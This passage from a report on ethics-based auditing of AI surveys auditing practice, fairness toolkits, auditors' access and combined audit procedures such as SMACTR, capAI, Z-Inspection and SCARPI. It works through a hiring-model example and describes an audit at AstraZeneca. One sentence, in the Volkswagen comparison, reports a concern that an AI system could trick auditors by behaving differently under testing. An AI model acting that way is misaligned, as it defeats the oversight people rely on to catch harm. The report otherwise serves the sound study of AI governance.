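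The auditors were less isolated. According to Schiff and colleagues, audit teams often included specialists in data science, ethics, data protection, compliance and law. An audit can also end the isolation of a company's teams, at least for a while. The auditor with the reluctant data scientists made them explain their work to the compliance and management teams in terms those teams could understand, and she regarded this as the success of the project.

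Auditors seldom involved people outside the company. They mostly spoke to technical staff, and also to risk managers, lawyers and executives. They sought out members of the public in only a few cases, for example by interviewing them. At the hiring company, the auditor would probably meet the data scientists several times but never speak to a rejected applicant. There is better evidence that audits exclude affected people than that any one department is isolated, because Schiff and colleagues asked all the auditors which people they consulted, while the accounts of silos come from individual auditors.

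### What the auditors had in common

Some findings by Schiff and colleagues are evidence against the idea that auditing practice is fragmented. They contrast their results with those of Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who had found that auditors referred to practically no standards. The 34 people Schiff and colleagues interviewed mentioned dozens of regulations, standards and theoretical frameworks, and showed signs of converging on two of them, the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework.

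But the interviews took place in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and NIST had not yet published its final framework. The auditors were preparing for rules they expected to matter. Their shared interest in these documents made a common baseline more likely, but did not mean they were already applying one.

Auditors also followed broadly the same stages. Schiff and colleagues found that they planned, performed and reported their audits much as financial auditors do. The audits also matched the procedure that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 for audits inside a company, in which auditors set the scope, map the system, collect documents, test, reflect and follow up.

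The auditors' work within these stages varied widely. The choice of tools depended on the auditor and the client, and the auditors did not produce a consistent set of documents even when they started with a standard framework. Reporting was the weakest stage. Almost all reports were for readers inside the company, and many auditors had no specific way to judge whether an audit had succeeded. Some considered it a success if the client carried out their recommendations, which connects findings to decisions in a way that isolated use does not.

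The evidence best supports two parts of the 2021 claim. Most organisations in the interview study offered either a review of procedures or a way to test models, but not both, and auditors and toolmakers concentrated on a few values. The evidence is weaker that audits usually cover one stage of a system's life or involve one team. The idea that auditors apply a single tool and then stop fits the interviews worst, although nobody has measured how often companies that never hire an auditor do this.

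Many of the auditors who described their work in detail combined frameworks and tools, but each did so differently. Two firms could audit the hiring company's model with sensible mixtures of questions and tests and still produce findings that the company's managers could not compare.

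## Why are they used in isolation?

Researchers who analysed toolkits, watched people try them and interviewed auditors have suggested explanations for isolated use that range from the habits of academics to the business plans of accounting firms. Some explanations account for audits that are too narrow, and others for broad audits whose results nobody can compare. No study has measured how much each possible cause contributes.

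### Separate fields of research

In his 2023 review, Mökander wrote that research on technology-oriented and process-oriented audits was flourishing, but that the two strands "seldom have dialogue with each other". Computer scientists and social scientists typically build tools for specific tasks, such as detecting bias, while scholars of organisations or systems engineering are more likely to propose procedures and assign responsibilities. A fairness researcher may therefore publish a program without explaining who in a company should act on the result, and a management scholar may publish a procedure without explaining which test to run.

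This is plausible, but Mökander did not count citations or joint papers between the two strands, which would be a simple way to check. His review also includes a counter-example from Hasan and colleagues, who drew on four years of advising and auditing companies and described broad risk assessments and narrow bias tests as dependent on each other. A lack of contact between academics would matter little if practitioners could easily combine their work, but it matters more if the separation is built into the tools practitioners download.

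### Toolkits for individual developers

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill looked for this kind of separation in 27 AI ethics toolkits. In May and June 2021 they searched recent research papers and Google, where they used phrases a practitioner might use, such as "AI fairness toolkit". They found 57 candidates and chose 27 for their variety and for signs that people used them. Technology companies had produced or helped to produce 16 of these. For each toolkit, the researchers recorded how its makers described ethics, who the makers expected to do the work, and what the work involved.

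Most of the toolkit makers treated ethics as technical work for individual developers or data scientists. Many designed their toolkits to fit into particular model-building software, which a lawyer or recruiter would struggle to use. They often recommended consulting other people, but gave little advice on how to find them or what to do if a manager disagreed with them. They expected change to come from private reflection or a team discussion. Only one toolkit included resources to help employees organise at work. Another, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, gave community groups questions to ask officials and vendors about a system.

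Wong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the toolkit format. Toolkits are meant to be usable anywhere, so their makers leave out the circumstances of any particular company, and users have to supply them. For example, the hiring company's data scientist would have to find out who could withdraw an unfair model. Some makers also gave users little reason to look for more evidence. According to one toolkit's documentation, a model is fair if it passes every fairness metric. IBM was more careful, acknowledging that the metrics in AI Fairness 360 do not capture everything that fairness can mean.

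The study is good evidence that popular toolkits made isolated use easy. But Wong and colleagues read documents and did not observe users, who might have ignored the instructions or added steps of their own. They also chose the toolkits for variety, so the proportions may not apply to toolkits in general.

### Practitioners trying the toolkits

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, did observe users. Eleven practitioners completed their study. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. Each first spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict who needed extra tutoring, using about 650 records of Portuguese secondary school students. In an hour-long interview they then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and used it to look for and reduce unfairness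 in their model, thinking aloud as they worked.

Some participants changed the problem to suit the tool. Seven had started with models that predicted a number, and five of them switched to sorting students into categories after noticing that the toolkits supported this better. Most participants copied code from the tutorials, and only one thought through what the choice of a fairness measure or a sensitive feature might imply. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features, without considering whether other features might be proxies. At the hiring company, the same approach would remove sex from the data but leave the career gaps, which could be a proxy for it.

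The participants did not want to work alone, though. Several wished they could ask education or legal experts which features might introduce bias. Six found Fairlearn's visual dashboard useful, and some said they would need something like it to persuade managers. Participants thought the dashboard was the part of Fairlearn that would help them most with colleagues who were not engineers, but Fairlearn's developers had stopped work on it by the time the paper appeared.

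Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 56 practitioners completed at least one section. Of the 31 who answered a question about procedures, only five said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. Fifteen said it had none, and 11 were not sure. Fourteen of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. These answers suggest that one reason tools are used in isolation is that many companies have no procedure to connect them to. Without such a procedure, the hiring company's data scientist could use an excellent toolkit, find an impact ratio of 0.69, and still not know whose job it was to respond.

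The interviews are the most direct evidence that a tool can change the question its user asks. They can't show how often practitioners work alone, because the researchers had each participant work individually, with unfamiliar software and little time. The survey was small, and Deng and colleagues advertised it partly in online communities interested in machine learning and fairness. Companies whose employees don't join such communities may be even less prepared.

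### What an auditor can see

Outside auditors are also limited to the methods their access allows. By sending matched applications, an outside auditor could find that carers get fewer interviews, but not whether the model gave them low scores or recruiters ignored their high scores. The auditor also could not inspect the company's management, for instance by reading the minutes of the meeting where the company approved the model.

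An auditor invited by the company may have the opposite problem. The company might share its policies and risk assessment and let the auditor interview staff, but its model might come from a supplier that allows no outside tests. The auditor could then confirm that the company had asked the supplier about bias, but not that the supplier's answer was true.

Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik (2025), in *The AI-Fraud Diamond*, discuss three forms of access, which the table applies to the hiring model.

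| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only ("black box") | Vary an application and compare the results | How the model reached them, and who approved it |
| The model's internal workings ("white box") | Trace a score to parts of the model and search for rare failures | Whether recruiters follow the scores |
| Documents and context ("outside the box") | Check the source of the data, earlier test results and attempts to correct problems | Whether the model behaves as the documents claim |

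According to Zweers and colleagues, most voluntary audits provide only the first form. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) likewise reports that independent auditors have serious difficulty getting data and information. Mökander mentions the researcher Alex Engler's objection that, without specific legislation, companies can refuse to share their data and models.

Even a cooperative company may not have the evidence. Verma and colleagues write that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. Datasets from outside vendors may come with little information about how people labelled them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes how online platforms assemble their content moderation from many firms' products, so an auditor may have to investigate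 several companies to understand one system.

Limited access is the best-supported explanation for narrow audits by outsiders, because several sources report it independently and it directly rules out certain methods. It does not explain isolated use inside a company, since the hiring company's data scientist may have access to the model, the data and a compliance officer and still run only one test.

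### What clients pay for

Even an auditor with full access is limited if the client wants only one kind of answer. In Tech Monitor, Kazim, of the audit vendor Holistic AI, describes two extremes in the market. Some clients want light-touch help, such as general guidance, an ethics strategy or a boost to their reputation, and the auditors may do little more than give a presentation. Others want a forensic audit of their data and algorithms. A forensic audit can show how a model treats different groups, which light-touch help will not, but on its own it may not show whether the client's managers could respond to a problem.

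Terzis and colleagues argue that the choice of method is a commercial decision, since methods differ in cost and in the risk to a company's reputation. Interviews and document reviews take up employees' time across the company, while a test that produces a single score is less disruptive. A client that fears bad publicity also has a reason to choose a question on which it expects to do well. A law that prescribes one measure gives clients another reason to buy that measure alone.

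The auditors interviewed by Schiff and colleagues also said that they negotiated the scope of audits with their clients and that money for AI ethics was scarce. However, all of this is testimony or argument, and some of it comes from people who sell audits. A comparison of contracts would show how often auditors offered a broader audit and how often clients refused it.

### Departments that do not cooperate

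Departments of the same company can also buy audits separately. For example, the data science department might pay for a bias test and the legal department for a privacy review, without either having rejected a broader audit.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly individual accounts, like those of the auditors who described teams working in silos. For a study of fraud involving AI, Zweers and colleagues interviewed four current or former auditors from two of the largest accounting firms. One said that audit teams lacked technical skills and that their work with IT staff was limited and often ineffective.

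The survey by Deng and colleagues suggests that practitioners are open to cooperation. Of 27 respondents, 21 said they would involve legal and regulatory experts in a fairness issue, and 20 said they would involve experts on the business. Respondents may not do what they say they would, but their answers make it more likely that budgets, deadlines and reporting lines prevent cooperation than that engineers do not want advice.

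### No common standard and many private ones

An auditor with enough money, access and cooperation would still have to decide which methods to combine. Verma and colleagues contrast AI with finance and healthcare, where auditors have established tools, measures and procedures. Terzis and colleagues found few, if any, studies that directly compared the effectiveness of different methods for auditing social media. Without such comparisons, an auditor can't easily tell whether a second method would cover what the first misses or only repeat what it covers.

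Auditors improvise because they lack standards, which is why two of them can produce such different reports on the same system. The lack of standards is a less convincing explanation for narrow audits, because a standard can also be narrow. Terzis and colleagues worry that large firms will prefer procedures they can repeat for every client, although assessing a system's effects on society often requires methods designed for the case. If every auditor of hiring software calculated the same impact ratio in the same way, their findings would be easy to compare, but the auditors might all miss the penalty for carers.

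Some firms may also benefit from the lack of a common standard. Terzis and colleagues list the products of the four largest accounting firms: PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit, EY's Trusted AI, KPMG's Responsible AI, and Deloitte's Trustworthy AI Framework. A firm with its own framework can offer clients something its competitors cannot, and clients who have arranged their records to suit that framework may hesitate to change auditors.

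Financial auditing provides a precedent. Drawing on a history of the accounting firms, Terzis and colleagues write that the firms promoted many of the laws that made audits compulsory, but for over a century resisted laws about how to carry them out. They also note that under the European Union's rules for very large online platforms, the audited company proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. They fear that companies will choose auditors whose benchmarks suit them, and that auditor and client will come to depend on each other.

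This evidence comes from legal texts, advertising and companies' responses to public consultations, and it shows a motive more clearly than an effect. Terzis and colleagues do not document a case in which an auditor rejected a better method because a competitor owned it. Auditors also write their own frameworks when they can't find a suitable one, so a private framework is not proof of a commercial strategy. Private frameworks can also be broad; PwC, for example, advertises its toolkit as covering a company's AI from end to end. Commercial ownership is therefore a better explanation for why firms' findings are hard to compare than for why any one audit is narrow.

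### Reasons to keep audits separate

A separate audit can be more rigorous, because a specialist in testing hiring software with matched applications will probably do it better than a generalist working through a long checklist. Mökander considers such narrow tests well suited to gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends that auditors specialise differently, by examining one use of a system at a time. A language model that screens job applicants can harm different people from one that writes hospital admission notes, even if both use the same underlying software.

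Combining the work can also weaken a specialist's findings. Terzis and colleagues consider a large firm that hires a subcontractor to examine an algorithm. The firm may not understand the work well enough to supervise it, and the subcontractor may soften its criticism to win more contracts. Lead auditors of multinational companies already have trouble supervising the auditors of foreign subsidiaries, whose work is much more familiar to them. At the company that scores job applicants, a subcontractor's discovery that carers get lower scores might become one cautious sentence in a long report about governance. If the specialist published it separately, applicants could read the whole finding.

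Independence is a stronger reason. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons from audits in other fields, warns that auditors can be compromised when the audited company selects, pays or employs them. A nondisclosure agreement may also let the company decide whether anyone else sees the findings. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that Europe needs audits by researchers and civil society groups as well as the audits the law requires.

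Outsiders may also notice different problems. Mökander cites a study by DeVos and colleagues in which ordinary users found harmful behaviour that formal testing had missed. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than internal teams. Terzis and colleagues fear that as auditing becomes a professional service, there will be less room for the inventive investigations by academics and journalists that first drew attention to algorithmic harm.

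Different baselines can be legitimate too. Mökander and Floridi describe an ethics-based audit as a way to identify and communicate whichever values a system embodies, and they do not want auditors to turn ethics into a single code. Mökander also reports Light and Panai's view that auditors should support a range of ethical approaches rather than try to make organisations' values agree. Communities may even differ over which data an auditor should have. A participant in Deng and colleagues' study noted that datasets in Sweden do not commonly record race, whereas Wong and colleagues describe a toolkit whose discrimination tests come from US employment guidelines.

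A carers' organisation could reasonably judge the hiring model by how many carers get interviews, and a privacy group could judge it by how much the company asks about applicants' families. A joint verdict might hide their disagreement. But neither group would have to abandon its baseline to read the other's evidence, and the company would need both reports before deciding what to ask applicants.

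### Separation by design and by accident

These arguments justify separation only when it protects something, such as an auditor's expertise, independence or choice of values. A campaign group that refuses money from the hiring company accepts worse access so that it is free to publish. The company's internal auditors may work apart from the data scientists to judge the model impartially.

Some isolation does not make auditors more independent or more skilled. For example, a bias test and a privacy review may never be compared because two departments have separate budgets. A supplier's contract may happen to omit the right to test the model, or a research grant may pay for a new tool but not for a trial in a company. These arrangements only make it less likely that someone will notice when one review's advice undermines the other.

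The two kinds of separation can look identical from outside, since each produces two reports by people who did not work together. One way to tell them apart is to check who receives both reports. Auditors often have good reasons to gather evidence and reach their judgements separately, but the managers who decide whether to keep using the model have much less reason to read only one report. Even if the campaign group keeps its methods secret until it publishes, the hiring company can still compare the group's results with its own tests and records.

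## How would a combined procedure work?

A company that compares the reports it happens to receive can still end up with two bias tests and no review of its training data. Mökander and colleagues argued in three steps that someone should plan the coverage in advance.

They started from the observation that ethical failures can enter a system at many points in its life. At the hiring company, managers might set a bad goal, data scientists might choose skewed records, recruiters might misuse the scores, and a retrained model might behave differently from the last one. When something goes wrong, people tend to look for the one component that failed. Mökander and colleagues use a borrowed term for this tendency, the "fallacy of the broken part". They warn that anyone who examines the parts of a self-learning system separately may miss how they affect each other.

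Each auditing method reveals only some of these failures. A fairness test can show that one group gets fewer interviews, but not why. A review of the code can't show that recruiters accept every score without thinking.

They concluded that auditors should combine the methods in a process that monitors each stage of a system's life, and that developers should use the findings when building the next version.

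The first two steps are well supported, and they imply that an auditor with a single method will miss problems. But the conclusion also requires that an auditor with several methods will get someone to correct those problems, which the two steps do not establish.

### The seven criteria

Mökander and colleagues recognised that adding methods would not be enough. They looked at earlier attempts to design and pilot audits, and concluded that a good procedure has to meet seven criteria:

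- Holistic: the auditor treats the software as part of a wider setting of people and rules. To judge whether the hiring model is biased, for example, the auditor should know how recruiters chose applicants before they had it.
- Traceable: the company assigns responsibilities and records its decisions, so that somebody can later find out who approved the model and why.
- Accountable: people who behave unethically face proportional sanctions.
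- Strategic: the company's policies and incentives support its values. Recruiters whose bonuses depend only on how fast they fill posts have little reason to think about fairness.
- Dialectic: the auditor and the developers work out together which questions matter, and the auditor makes sure that somebody answers them adequately.
- Continuous: the auditor keeps watching the system's effects over time.
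- Driving re-design: the findings lead to changes in the system.

Mökander and colleagues call the criteria aspirational and doubt that any procedure will satisfy them all. Some also conflict. For example, an auditor who develops methods with the data scientists may find it awkward to recommend sanctions against them. Mökander and colleagues suggest that when a system fails, both its owner and its auditor should lose their licences. This assumes a licensing scheme, but the audits they describe are voluntary, and the hiring company may not need a licence to score applicants.

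In a companion paper, Mökander and Axente (2021) listed eleven points at which an audit could influence a system. Seven concern the organisation more than the software: its vision statement, principles, ethics boards, stakeholder consultation, staff training, incentives and reporting channels. The other four are product development, deployment and redesign, periodic audits, and output monitoring. Many companies already have several of these in some form, so a combined procedure could often link existing activities instead of adding new ones.

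### Does joining the methods help?

More findings are useful only if they reach someone who must act on them. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) note in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that audit results can be ambiguous, so they want auditors to identify the people who can respond to them. Mökander and colleagues concede that even after an audit exposes a flaw, power imbalances may prevent its correction.

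The hiring company might therefore gain more from one bias test whose results its head of recruitment had to respond to in writing than from five tests that nobody had to read. Some of the benefit that Mökander and colleagues expect from combining methods may come from assigning responsibility, which a company could also do for a single test.

The methods also need to rely on different evidence. The hiring model's true positive rate, false positive rate and precision all depend on the same record of who was qualified, so they are not three separate checks. Auditors would learn more by interviewing the person who created the record than by calculating a fourth metric from it.

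Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how combining different kinds of evidence can help an auditor. The company installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during tests, and Mökander and colleagues fear that an AI system could trick an auditor in a similar way. Inspectors who saw only the test results would have had no reason to object, but they might have noticed the difference if they had also measured emissions on the road.

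Every additional method takes money and staff time, and Mökander and colleagues warn that the burden may fall disproportionately on smaller companies. Researchers have measured these costs at the drug company AstraZeneca. Raji and colleagues describe the audit process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", so a company that retrains its model every month could hardly repeat it each time. An auditor with a fixed budget may also fund another questionnaire by shortening a test that would have found a fault.

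A long report can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the hiring company buys its model from a supplier, who says the model treats all groups equally. The company copies this claim into a questionnaire, and the auditor's software turns the answer into a green square on a chart. A reader may assume the square represents a test result. The auditor could reduce this risk by stating, next to each finding, who gathered the evidence and whether anyone checked it.

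No study seems to directly compare combined audits with separate ones. A good test would, at equal cost, give similar systems either a combined audit or the same checks by teams that did not communicate, and then count the faults that the companies corrected. In his 2023 review, Mökander called for linking the available methods, but left it to academic researchers to study how effective different procedures are in practice. The case for combining audits still rests mainly on reasoning and case reports, many of them written by the people who designed the procedures.

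### Procedures that follow a system's development

Several groups have designed combined procedures, including a three-layered approach to language models. One of the earliest is the internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020, when most of them worked at Google. A team of employees carries it out before a product launches. Its name, SMACTR, stands for its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The artifacts are documents written by the auditors, the engineers, or both.

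In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles apply to it. The product team hands over its project plan and confirms its ethical objectives. The auditors then write a social impact assessment and an ethical review. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

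In the mapping stage, the auditors record who is working on the system and interview them. The interviews may reveal that a decision that looks sensible to one team can cause trouble when combined with another team's decision. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique for listing the ways a product could fail and what would happen if it did.

The auditors then collect datasheets, model cards and design records, and use a checklist to find what is missing. If the engineers never wrote one of these documents, the auditors may require them to write it now.

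During testing, the auditors try to provoke the failures they listed, starting with the most serious. They rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They also compile a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that others can reconstruct the main decisions.

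Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two imaginary projects, in which the auditors' findings inform the decision about whether to launch. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors learn from the datasheet that about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger, and they find in tests that the system works less well for some underrepresented groups. The company could retrain it on more varied images, let customers decide whether to switch the feature on, and go ahead with the launch. The second project is a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death, and a false alarm could break up a family, so the company might delay or cancel the project.

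Raji and colleagues do not specify how a company should choose which systems to audit, or how similar the results for different groups must be before a system is acceptable. Most of the work in their procedure takes place before launch, although they recommend further adversarial testing of products already in use. They acknowledge that employees who audit their own company share its interests, and warn that audits could become mere reputation management.

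*capAI*, which Floridi and colleagues published in March 2022, covers more of a system's life, in five stages: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. They wrote it to help organisations comply with the EU's AI Act, then a draft, which classed AI systems for recruitment as high-risk.

An organisation that uses capAI produces three documents. The longest is an internal review protocol, which the organisation follows through the five stages to assess whether it is aware of possible failures and has the resources to prevent or correct them. The protocol is confidential, but the organisation may disclose it to support a contract or answer a legal challenge. The second document is a summary datasheet for a public EU database. The third is an optional scorecard that describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance to customers and others.

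The hiring company could therefore use one investigation to manage its risks, meet a legal duty and inform applicants. It would also have to explain its trade-offs, such as choosing one definition of fairness over another. But applicants who read the scorecard would have to trust that it accurately summarised a protocol only the company could see. Floridi and colleagues reason that organisations can avoid the most common failures by adopting a standard process that others can audit. This is plausible, but a company could follow the process carefully and still give itself generous answers.

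### Procedures that bring in more people

Z-Inspection depends less on standard documents and more on discussion. *Z-Inspection®* (2021) presents it as the first process for assessing trustworthy AI in practice. The process uses the principles of the European Commission's expert group and has three phases, according to Interoperable Europe.

In the set-up phase, the organisers bring together specialists in ethics, law, technology and the relevant field, and representatives of users or affected people, and agree on the scope. In the assessment phase, the team works through scenarios of how people might use the system and what could go wrong. It then relates the problems to the EU requirements and looks for conflicts between values, returning to earlier questions as it learns more. In the last phase, the team tries to resolve these conflicts and makes recommendations.

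A team at the hiring company could include a recruiter, a lawyer, a data scientist and someone from a carers' organisation. The carers' representative might ask what happens to people with a four-year gap in their careers, which a data scientist testing for differences by sex might not think to ask.

*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a project that used Z-Inspection while a system was still being designed. The system predicts type 2 diabetes from a score that combines many genetic differences. Participants used Z-Inspection to compare their early design decisions with the EU framework. The paper calls conversation across disciplines the core of the method and says inspectors should examine their own assumptions as well as the developers'.

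This flexibility makes the results harder to compare, because another team might discuss different scenarios and reach different conclusions. The process also does not cover the law in detail, and its recommendations are not binding unless the organisation decides to make them so. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) argues that the process can prepare an organisation for the administrative work of complying with the AI Act, and reports that using it in healthcare led to closer alignment with ethical principles and greater trust. The paper cites work led by Roberto Zicari, who also led the development of Z-Inspection, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

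DRESS-eAI collects information from different people through a questionnaire. Felländer, Rebane and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*, developed it at the AI Sustainability Center, a start-up in Stockholm. They modelled its six phases on an ISO standard for risk management:

- Phase A: describe the system, the people it affects and the policies that apply.
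- Phase B: scan for risks by asking employees in different roles more than 150 questions.
- Phase C: hold workshops to work out what could go wrong, and rank the possibilities by likelihood and severity.
- Phase D: choose countermeasures and make somebody responsible for each risk.
- Phase E: ask affected people and other stakeholders for their views, and revise the plan if necessary.
- Phase F: repeat the scan to see whether the countermeasures have worked.

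In the second phase, each question goes to the people whose role best equips them to answer it. Technical staff say whether they have tested the system for different error rates across groups. The person responsible for the business side says whether the organisation could shut down a malfunctioning system before it harmed anyone. They answer "yes", "in progress", "not sure" or "no", and the assessors can compare these answers with the organisation's published principles. At the hiring company, the assessors might find that the company promises fairness but its data scientists answered "not sure" to several questions about it.

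Felländer and colleagues tested the method on a system that resembles the hiring example. A deep learning model used 64 pieces of information about each job seeker to predict how far the person was from the labour market. Rules then assigned the person to one of three categories, which case workers could change. People involved in the project worried that the system might discriminate against groups such as foreign-born women.

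The assessors identified nine likely scenarios that could cause severe harm. The organisation redesigned the case workers' screen to discourage misuse of the predictions, wrote statements of the system's purpose and introduced ways to explain its results. It also set up a permanent ethics group, because nobody had been in charge of ethical AI. This is good evidence that DRESS-eAI can connect findings to decisions. Felländer and colleagues do not report whether foreign-born women were treated more fairly afterwards, so the case can't show that these were the right decisions.

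The method's main weakness is that it relies on self-assessment. Felländer and colleagues admit that such surveys can wrongly confirm their own effectiveness. If an employee mistakenly answers "yes" in both the first and last scans, the assessors will miss the problem both times. They therefore also collect comments from people in the organisation, but a direct test of the model would be a stronger check.

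### Auditing after launch

Most of these procedures assess a system at one point in time, but an adaptive system can change after the audit. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) propose applying continuous auditing, a method that accounting researchers introduced in 1989, to AI. Software automatically checks the system against fixed norms, almost in real time, and alerts an auditor to any deviations.

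At the hiring company, a program could recalculate the impact ratio after every batch of applications and send an alert if it fell below 0.80. The company would have to make the batches large enough that one decision would not change the ratio much. If ten people from each group applied on one day and the model selected four from one group and three from the other, the ratio would be 0.75. One more selection from the second group would have made it 1.

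Minkkinen and colleagues left the word "principles" out of their definition because software can only check a principle after somebody has turned it into a specific norm. Continuous auditing can therefore supplement the other methods but not replace them. The program could report the impact ratio every hour without anyone asking whether the company's idea of a qualified applicant was sensible. Continuous auditing also needs constant access to the system, so Minkkinen and colleagues consider it most suitable for internal auditors.

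Minkkinen and colleagues scored 38 existing tools and frameworks on six criteria for continuous auditing. Eight scored five or six points. capAI scored six, Z-Inspection three, and the procedure by Raji and colleagues two. These totals are a little misleading, because the researchers regard only three of the criteria as essential: that the auditing is automated, works in real time and repeats regularly. Z-Inspection and the procedure by Raji and colleagues met none of these three. capAI met all three on paper, although its main component is a review protocol, not monitoring software.

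The newest of these procedures, SCARPI, has auditors repeat the whole cycle. In *Keeping AI in Check*, Brackmann based it on a review of 57 papers, most of which offered general recommendations but no precise procedure. SCARPI connects AI audits to two guides many companies already use: COBIT, a framework for managing IT, and ISO 19011, a standard for auditing management systems.

SCARPI has four phases. In "define scope", the organisation sets the audit's objectives, criteria, methods, team and timetable. In "collect and assess", the auditors interview people inside and outside the organisation and test the model. In "reflect and plan", they compare the findings with the criteria, set a threshold for unacceptable risk and draw up a plan. In "implement", the engineers make the changes and leave any new problems for the next cycle unless they are critical.

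If someone discovers a critical failure, such as unlawful discrimination, the organisation must stop using the system or return to an earlier version. Brackmann authorises a designated body, such as an ethics board or senior management, to order either step, and requires a new audit before the system returns. The other procedures are less explicit about who can stop a system already in use. After each cycle, the organisation also publishes a statement that covers its methods, fairness measures and known remaining biases, but leaves out trade secrets.

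Brackmann criticises Raji and colleagues for treating audits as an internal matter and neglecting other stakeholders. The criticism is partly fair, since their auditors are employees who report mainly to colleagues, but Raji's team did want outsiders to join the ethical review. A bigger limitation, which Brackmann acknowledges, is that nobody has yet tested SCARPI in an organisation. An ethics board with the authority to stop a profitable system may still be reluctant to do so.

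### A combined audit of the hiring model

Suppose the hiring company's internal audit department examines the scoring model, following the five stages proposed by Raji and colleagues. Before the audit starts, the board decides that the head of recruitment must respond to the findings within a month and may suspend the model. SCARPI includes a similar arrangement.

During scoping, the company decides that its promise of fairness means people who can do the job equally well should have the same chance of an interview, whether they belong to group A or group B. The auditors will therefore need to know who can do the job.

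During mapping, they ask the data scientists how they decided which applicants to label as qualified. The data scientists say they used the label for applicants who were similar to past employees whom managers had rated highly. Nobody had checked whether the managers rated people fairly.

While collecting documents, the auditors learn that the model also uses postcodes, because the company hoped to favour people with short commutes. They test whether postcode is a proxy. Half of the 1,000 applicants belong to group B, but in some postcodes the share is 170 out of 200, or 85%. With Sharma's test and a minimum ratio of 4, the threshold is 80%, so the auditors flag these postcodes. When they then change only the postcode on real applications from these areas, the scores rise by an average of six points.

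Finally, the auditors calculate the impact ratio, which is 0.69.

The company could respond to any one of these findings in a way that seems reasonable but leaves the main problem in place.

| Finding | Possible response to this finding alone | What the other findings reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The impact ratio is 0.69 | Keep the model, because it selects 80% of qualified applicants in both groups | "Qualified" depends on ratings that nobody has checked |
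| "Qualified" means similar to employees whom managers rated highly | Mention this in the datasheet and carry on, because the ratings may be fair | If they are unfair, group B probably bears the cost |
| Postcode is a proxy for group B | Remove postcodes and retrain the model | The new model would learn from the same ratings and might find another proxy |

Together, the findings support a more drastic decision by the head of recruitment, who should stop using the scores and have the company create a better record of who is qualified before anyone retrains the model. The low ratio shows that group B is losing interviews. The company could defend this only by saying that fewer people in group B are qualified, and its evidence for that comes from the managers' ratings. The postcode test shows one way the model may be reproducing the managers' preferences. Selecting more people from group B would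 raise the impact ratio, but the company would still be ranking applicants by a doubtful standard.

The three findings do not prove that the managers were unfair. Group B might really have fewer qualified applicants this year. To find out, the company could invite a random sample of the applicants labelled unqualified to complete a short task, and have assessors mark it without knowing who did it. Suppose 20 of 70 people from group B pass, but only one of 50 from group A. This would suggest that about 100 of the 350 people in group B labelled unqualified could do the job. If few people from either group passed, the company would have more reason to trust the ratings, and could perhaps bring the model back without postcodes.

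The head of recruitment could have made the same decision after reading three separate reports, but the combined audit makes that decision more likely because one person has to respond to all the findings together. It also helps that the auditors interviewed the data scientists before testing the model, because they then knew that equal true positive rates would not be enough to determine whether it was fair.

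The audit would still have missed the lower scores for carers, because nobody included carers in its scope. A carers' representative might have raised the issue during scoping, and the auditors could then have varied the career gaps, just as they did the postcodes.

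## What have ethics-based audits achieved in practice?

Real audits are harder to judge than the imaginary one at the hiring company, because researchers have followed few of them from start to finish. Researchers have usually recorded what the auditors did rather than what later happened to the people the systems affected.

### A voluntary audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, give an unusually detailed account of an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. For 12 months they watched the company prepare for the audit and go through it, joining weekly meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people, some more than once. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although his university administered the money. The researchers disclosed this funding and described their work as academically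 independent. Both had argued for ethics-based auditing before the study.

AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles for data and AI: privacy and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and benefit to people and society. The company then wrote more specific commitments for each principle and an online playbook for employees. It also set up an internal advice service and a review board for high-risk uses of AI. In the last quarter of 2021, it hired a professional services firm to check whether the business was following the principles.

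The auditors examined the company's overall procedures and then looked more closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read documents, but did not test models or inspect code or datasets. One employee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. About four more people had worked full-time on introducing AI governance during 2020 and 2021. Technical tests would have taken more work.

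AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems its principles covered. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave some risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques. The company settled the matter with examples. The principles covered an automated test that sorted patients into different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

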